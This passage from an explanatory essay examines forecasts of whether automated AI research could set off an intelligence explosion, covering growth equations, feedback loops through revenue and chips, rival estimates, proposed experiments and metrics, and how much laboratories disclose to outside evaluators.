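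This also affects the calibration. The ECI combines many benchmarks, but e depends on the skills that researchers use. A one-point ECI gain from training mainly on research code could help the laboratory far more than the average point did, while a one-point gain that came mostly from better image understanding could hardly help at all.

### Growth spurts

AI will also improve some parts of model training more easily than others. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If it keeps halving the compute for that process, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1. The first halving makes the run 1.33 times as efficient as before, but the fourth makes it only 1.06 times as efficient as it was after the third. Further halvings can never make the run more than twice as efficient as it was at the start.

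Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a *growth spurt*. During a spurt, the loop can pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration, because the test uses the elasticities at that moment. It stops passing once the part that AI cannot improve dominates the total. A spurt can also end because a component reaches a natural limit. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it run more than twice as fast on that chip.

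They expect AI to help most where people or programs can check a result cheaply, such as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which need expensive training runs to test. A speedup measured at one laboratory therefore cannot show by itself whether a long acceleration has begun. It would help to know which parts of the training process improved, and how much of the total cost those parts still make up.

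### Loops through revenue, compute and chips

All of these models hold hardware fixed, but better AI also brings in revenue, which developers can spend on more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method for determining when several such feedback loops together produce explosive growth.

Two sectors, software and chips, illustrate their method. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either sector raises the pace of improvement in that sector by 0.7 per cent and in the other by 0.4 per cent. Progress in either sector alone would slow down, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the pace in each rises by 1.1 per cent, so together they accelerate. With more sectors of different strengths, the equivalent number is the largest *eigenvalue* of the table of effects, and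 the threshold is still 1. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and Halperin's team found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for a model with economic loops but have not yet estimated it. A rough calculation for a single company shows how much these loops could matter. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year while the best ECI score has risen about 15 points a year, so each point has coincided with about 7 per cent more revenue. The table gives the total strength of the loops, assuming that additions to compute rise in line with revenue and that compute has a two-thirds weight in research effort. The threshold is 1.

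| Share of revenue growth due to capability | With fourfold uplift | With twofold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Half | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| All | 1.36 | 1.08 |

The figures in the last row are too high, because revenue also grows when companies find new customers or take them from rivals. Investors still provide much of the money that laboratories spend. But the table shows that the loop through revenue could be as strong as the one through research, so a forecast that leaves it out may miss much of the feedback.

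But this loop is slow. Software can improve the next experiment within days, while new data centres and chip factories take years to build. Political resistance can slow it further. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The loop through the economy as a whole also looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

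### Forecasts that fill the gaps with judgement

Because data are missing at several points in the loop, every forecast contains some numbers that its authors had to choose. For each forecast, the table lists the choice that seems to matter most.

| Forecast | Result | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | The loop is not yet self-sustaining | How much research effort one ECI point adds |
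| Tadepalli | Explosion in 49% of draws | How fast AI becomes cheaper to run |
| Chan and colleagues | Ten times today's pace about 1.5 years after full automation | The return to research stays near 1.4 and nothing else limits progress |
| Davidson and Houlden | About 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year | The range chosen for r |
| AI Futures Project | AI research close to fully automated within a few years | How good AI becomes at choosing what to research |

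To get their estimate of a year and a half, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They also assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, as it does today. Progress then becomes ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings, or some 17 months. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

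That result depends on the individual values of λ and β, not only on their ratio r. Ho and Whitfill themselves consider a λ above 1 unrealistic. The table keeps r the same and lowers both exponents.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 87% | 32 months |

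The calculation is also cautious because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion *tokens* (the units of text that models read and write) a day. If a day of research work takes 500,000 tokens and expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models, that would match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If such a workforce tripled the pace of progress from the first day, the 17 months would shrink to about six. But if a shortage of experimental compute lowered r below 1, the pace would never reach ten times its starting level through this loop.

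Tadepalli reports that Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If every value in that range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there would be a 58 per cent chance that r is above 1. This is close to their 60 per cent chance of a large acceleration, though the two need not match, since a big initial jump can bring years of progress even if r is below 1. Halving both ends of the range would reduce the chance that r is above 1 to 27 per cent. The evidence in the earlier section on research effort does not rule out either range.

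The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, emphasises *research taste*, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Better taste could make up for a shortage of compute. If one experiment in ten teaches a laboratory something useful and better choices raise this to three in ten, the same chips produce three times as many useful results. Tadepalli counts an AI that chooses experiments better than any person only as a more efficient worker on that task, and acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste. Nobody has measured how taste improves as models become more capable, so the AI Futures Project has to estimate that relationship by judgement. The success rate also cannot exceed ten in ten, so any further gains would have to come from experiments that teach more.

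Other forecasters do not use the growth equation. METR asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction, whether the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. In August 2025, the median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. Respondents can take account of obstacles that no equation includes, such as regulation, but a reader cannot tell which assumptions produced their answers.

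### Stretching a model beyond its data

Economists have tested these growth equations in fields where the number of researchers rose gradually. Automation could multiply that number by a thousand almost overnight. With the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, the equation implies that such an increase would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Past data provide little support for this estimate, because no field has ever had such a jump.

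Trammell (2026) makes this objection in detail in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Some research steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers there are (see the section on compute and time). Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of a factory's production line, would let more people work at once, but someone has to develop them first.

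Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology* and asks how fast it improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual results hold. If it falls behind the inputs but still improves faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

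The objection weakens the case for a software explosion more than the case against one. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, a software explosion on fixed inputs doesn't occur in Trammell's model either. If software has improved faster, which is the usual argument for an explosion, one still might not occur, because an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient.

Modellers can reply that automated researchers are easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the others know and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-time gain, and he still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. But he adds that today's systems have a disadvantage because copies of one model share the same biases. In his example, Einstein and Bohr together may have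 moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

The more general reply, given in the opening section, is that the equations may describe the period before they break down. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which describes the early spread of many things that later level off. The reply works for the period soon after automation, unless the early jump in researchers is already more than a laboratory can use.

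Ord is more critical of the prediction that A becomes infinite on a certain date, because that prediction depends on the mathematical form that economists happen to use. In the standard equation, the growth rate rises with a power of A. If it rises with the logarithm of A instead, growth is still faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date.

Whether A becomes infinite at a finite date might matter little in practice, as the opening section's example shows. There, the first doubling took 8 months and r was 1.3, so ten doublings took 37 months and A became infinite before month 43. If the growth rate instead follows the logarithm of A, starting from A = 2, the first three doublings take 8, 4.7 and 3.3 months, and all ten take 28. By month 43, A has doubled about 40 times, a trillionfold increase. So the curve without an infinite date is faster for most of the period, and we could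 not tell from early measurements which curve progress was following.

Whether growth accelerates at all is a separate question, and Ord is doubtful. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion.

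## What better evidence would require

Every forecast of the feedback loop depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well, most of which describe what happens inside AI laboratories. Anthropic says that how much AI speeds up AI development can't be measured with public benchmarks and requires direct evidence from inside the companies. But outsiders could measure some of these numbers with their own experiments.

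| Missing quantity | Evidence that would supply it |
|---|---|
| How easily labour can replace experimental compute (σ) | Trials that give teams random amounts of each |
| How far software gains depend on scale and on data | Training runs of several sizes that vary algorithms and data separately |
| How much research effort a more capable model adds (e) | Trials that give researchers different models |
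| Growth of algorithmic efficiency (A) | The training compute of models released since 2024 |
| Growth of research effort (R) | Spending on staff, experiments and research inference compute |
| What AI contributes on its own | The share of technical advances that AI made |

### Random budgets of compute and labour

Laboratories probably give more compute to the projects they find most promising. If those projects then achieve more, nobody can tell whether the compute helped or the ideas were better to begin with. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each researcher improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour too, though they warn that this is expensive.

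The changes in such a trial would have to be large. The table below shows how much research effort rises under the CES formula, with equal weights for labour and compute, when a laboratory adds labour but no compute.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0.7 | 1.38× | 2.4× | 3.7× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2 | 1.46× | 4.3× | 30× |

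If a trial doubles the staff, the results for σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 differ by about 6 per cent, which would be too small to detect given the ordinary variation between projects. If it increases the staff a hundredfold, they differ by a factor of five, but no laboratory will add that many people to a project for an experiment.

A laboratory could run controlled trials with AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute for people. It could put one agent or a hundred on the same problem, with a small or a large budget for experiments, and repeat each combination many times from the same starting point.

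The result would apply to agents but not necessarily to people. As METR's NanoGPT test suggests, a hundred copies might do little better than ten because they all have the same ideas. To tell this apart from a shortage of compute, the experimenters would also have to raise the compute budget. If a hundred copies still do no better with ten times the compute, a shortage of compute was not the cause.

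### How many teams a trial needs

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. A laboratory could test whether it does by giving some teams a model that scores one point higher than the other teams' model. Nobody has published how much output varies between teams in an AI laboratory, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

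Suppose the better model raises the natural logarithm of a team's output by 0.15, which is about 16 per cent more output. Suppose also that log output has a standard deviation of 0.5 across teams, so a team one standard deviation above the average produces about 1.65 times as much as a typical team. The number of teams needed in each arm of the trial is then

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.5² / 0.15² ≈ 174

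The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With two arms, the trial needs about 348 teams. Few laboratories, if any, have that many teams doing comparable work.

Even this trial could only distinguish an effect of 0.15 per point from no effect. It would be more useful to distinguish 0.15 from the 0.09 that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the recent past, but detecting that difference of 0.06 would require about 1,090 teams per arm.

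The laboratory could compare models that are further apart. Over five ECI points, effects of 9 and 15 per cent per point add up to about 0.45 and 0.75, and 44 teams per arm are enough to distinguish the two. But the result, like the 9 per cent figure, would be an average that could hide a recent rise.

An experiment can also use a *crossover* design, in which every team works with one model for a while and then with the other, in random order. Each team is then its own comparison, so lasting differences between teams cancel out. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a team's log output in one period and its log output in another.

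| Design | Teams needed in total for an effect of 0.15 |
|---|---|
| Separate groups | 348 |
| Separate groups, adjusted for output before the trial | 178 |
| Every team uses both models, one period each | 52 |
| Every team alternates, four periods with each model | 13 |

The last figure is optimistic because it assumes that the better model helps every team equally and that nothing carries over from one period to the next. But a team keeps the code and ideas it got from the better model after switching back. Longer periods or a break between them would reduce this problem, but eight one-month periods already take most of a year.

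Researchers also have to decide what counts as output. If all teams work on the same problem, such as speeding up training code, a program can measure their results. For open-ended research, experts who don't know which model a team used would have to grade the results, and their disagreements would add to the variation between teams.

METR encountered refusals in trials that compare AI with no AI. It also expects such trials to become more expensive over time, because the extra effort people need to finish the same tasks without AI will keep growing.

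### Training runs at several scales

In existing experiments on the sources of software progress, Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed, while Patel and Han varied both data and model design but stopped at 10^19 FLOP. A fuller experiment would pair old and new algorithms with old and new data, and train each of the four combinations at several sizes.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates at several scales because their calibration assumes that better software and more training compute raise capability in the same way. Suppose new algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 at 10^19 FLOP and 9 at 10^22, while new data reduce it by a factor of 10 at the smaller scale and 4 at the larger. Small runs alone would exaggerate the importance of data and hide how the gain from algorithms depends on growing compute.

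The cost rises in proportion to the size of the run. The figures below assume a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Size of each run | One run | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $14,000 | $56,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | $5.6 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $560 million |

A fair comparison also requires tuning the settings of each combination, which could multiply these costs. A university could probably afford the first row, but would then have to extrapolate across four orders of magnitude to runs of 10^26 FLOP. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether an innovation works at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

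One reader of the essay doubted that experiments would add much, and struggled to think of useful data that existing machine-learning research doesn't already cover. The reader would instead study what keeps AI from doing the tasks that an intelligence explosion requires, such as its need for many examples or its inability to learn on the job, and measure how quickly those limitations shrink.

For some of the proposals, publishing old results might be quicker than running new experiments, because laboratories presumably compare algorithms and datasets at several scales before every large training run. But papers on new methods rarely report how many people and failed experiments it took to find them, which an estimate of the return to research needs. Patel and Han's runs also produced a new estimate of data's contribution, using models and datasets that were already public.

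Ho and Whitfill don't expect the experiments they propose to settle the question, partly because an analyst could still put good measurements into the wrong growth model. They also see a use for cheaper methods, such as checking whether most advances come from laboratories with a lot of compute, which would suggest that compute is the scarcer input, or from the same few researchers, which would suggest that talent is.

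### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that laboratories could measure and, in their view, feasibly share. The list includes the training compute of models released since 2024, for which public estimates have become uncertain, and the compute used in post-training. They also ask for total research spending and how it is split between staff, data, experimental compute and research inference compute. Staff figures would separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior employees.

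A company could supply much of this without revealing how much compute it owns, because an analyst needs only the growth rate of each input and its share of spending. But both are necessary. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold, but didn't give the share itself. A matching 100-fold increase in its AI labour would by itself have raised research effort by about 5 per cent if AI labour averaged 1 per cent of research spending, and by nearly 60 per cent if it averaged 10 per cent.

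A laboratory could publish its total research spending together with a price index for its research inputs, which outsiders lack. If spending rises fourfold while input prices fall by 20 per cent on average, research effort has grown fivefold.

The share of advances made by AI is the hardest item to define. CSET suggests counting the improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. But this count could mislead because it ignores the size of each improvement. If AI finds 90 improvements that each save 0.1 per cent of training compute, and people find ten that each save 5 per cent, AI has made 90 per cent of the advances but contributed only about 15 per cent of the total gain. Laboratories should therefore also report how much compute each advance saves.

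Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. This survey would cost almost nothing. Suppose a manager answers 1.2×, 1.5× and 1.8×. The last answer implies a λ of about 0.85, so duplicated effort wastes only a little of the increase. The first two answers multiply to 1.8, which is consistent with σ being 1, and they imply a weight of about 0.7 for compute.

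As the CES table shows, asking managers about the effect of doubling an input would reveal little about σ, because they would have to tell a gain of 33 per cent from one of 41 per cent, and nobody's intuition is that precise. Asking about a hundredfold increase in labour would distinguish the possible values of σ, but no manager has experienced such a change. The survey therefore seems more useful for estimating the weight of compute and the amount of duplicated effort.

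METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, instead of individual researchers, because they are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth. In its 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which METR considers weak evidence. To encourage careful answers, it suggests actually taking away people's access for a month with some probability, so that exaggerating has consequences. It would also ask employers, who receive most of the benefit when their staff work faster.

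### Metrics that companies could track

One-off experiments would not show how automation changes from month to month. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking these changes. About half mainly concern how well people can oversee automated research. The table lists the metrics most directly relevant to the pace of progress, with the paper's ratings and the main weakness of each.

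| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of AI research | High | Low | Tests are tidier than real research |
| People, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Doesn't show what caused the fall |
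| Staff reports of productivity | High | Low | Subjective |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Staff numbers also change for other reasons |
| Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High | Companies may define activities differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Also rises with compute prices and larger training runs |

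The most sensitive metric in the table is the division of compute, which would also reveal research inference compute. Companies probably track it already to plan their data centres, so the main obstacle is getting them to share it.

Another useful metric would be the share of time that researchers spend coding, which the uplift formula needs to convert faster coding into faster research. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their time, using AI to classify what is on their screens. It would miss time spent thinking away from a computer, and staff may object to the monitoring.

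Some of these numbers could move in unexpected directions. Automation might shrink a laboratory's research staff, but the laboratory might instead hire more people, because they could become more valuable as long as AI cannot do everything. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together.

They also warn that most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened, and that a small change in a metric could correspond to a large effect. For example, automating the last 5 per cent of the work would barely change a chart of automation, but human tasks would no longer limit the speed of research.

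### Which indicators would separate the rival views

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on automated AI research with researchers, forecasters and policy experts, some from frontier laboratories. Its report, published in January 2026, describes four views of what might happen. The right-hand column below lists observations that would fit each view.

| View | What happens | What an observer would see |
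|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the work, and the gains compound | Productivity keeps multiplying as bottlenecks disappear |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but improvements get too hard to find | Nearly full automation, with capabilities levelling off |
| Amdahl's law | AI does only certain kinds of work | The same human tasks keep holding up progress |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new work that AI can't do | Researchers stay busy, but their tasks change |

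In the earlier formula for partial speedups, the parts that stay slow limit the total gain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Measuring only the speed of progress is not enough to distinguish all four views. A fizzle and Amdahl's law both end in slower progress, so telling them apart also requires data on how much work people still do. An expanding pie could bring very rapid progress, which might look like the start of an explosion without data on what staff were doing.

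The workshop report rates three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect: the length of tasks that AI can complete, measurements of research progress such as effective compute, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. It rates three others as highly valuable but harder to collect: how well AI handles messy tasks, how well it learns new skills as it works, and the size and sophistication of the tasks that laboratories delegate to it.

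CSET also arranges research tasks on a ladder, from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy. The time AI takes to get from one rung to the next might help predict when it will reach the top. When the report came out, CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Shadow evaluations and METR's newer tasks now test some of the judgement involved, but neither tests whether AI could direct a laboratory's research.

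The participants still doubted that more data would end the disagreement, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. For example, AI models at the time were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict rapid improvement once better ones arrived. CSET concludes that it may be difficult to detect an explosion, or to rule one out, before it happens.

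Researchers who expect compute to limit AI progress and those who don't both have good reason to say in advance which results would change their minds. The first group could, for example, say how large a gain from a hundredfold increase in AI labour would prove them wrong. The result would not settle the whole dispute, but it would be harder to reinterpret afterwards.

### Secrecy, incentives and results that go out of date

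Chan and colleagues point out that many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. For the most sensitive metrics, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals protect individual companies but can hide what matters most, a sharp acceleration at one of them. If one of five equally large companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only 20 per cent.

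Companies have reasons to overstate or understate automation, and a vaguely defined metric is especially easy to manipulate. A company can redefine AI-led work more easily than it can falsify an audited compute bill. Outside organisations could also survey staff at several companies with the same questions, so that no company designs its own survey.

Legal requirements could also have unwanted effects. Some CSET participants with government experience said laboratories had been willing to share information informally. Strict rules might put lawyers in charge of what companies disclose, and could keep requiring metrics long after better ones exist.

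Rapid AI progress is a problem for every kind of evidence. At 15 ECI points a year, the best model's score rises by ten points during an eight-month trial, so the results describe tools that researchers may no longer use. Experimenters can reduce this problem by keeping old models available and repeating the same test with each new one. The results would then show how the benefit of an extra point changes, which is more useful for forecasting than one precise estimate for an outdated model.

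### What has begun to appear

Two METR researchers who worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper said in a September 2026 note that laboratories had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more.

Outside evaluators have since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to employees'. The researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and could ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details.

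Anthropic had broader redaction rights in the November assessment, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, but outsiders need this information to estimate the return to research. As a reasonable compromise, evaluators could calculate growth rates and spending shares inside the company and publish only those.

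OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them credible choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI later released data on the *perplexity* of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so such scores over time could help show how fast a company's software improves. An analyst would also need each model's training compute to calculate that rate.

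Laws have contributed little evidence so far. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, and a California law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. CSET found in January 2026 that the California law and the EU's code of practice revealed little about how far companies had automated their research. It suggests that companies could give detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public. The United States could start with voluntary reports to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and CSET thinks the government could use existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, if companies refused.
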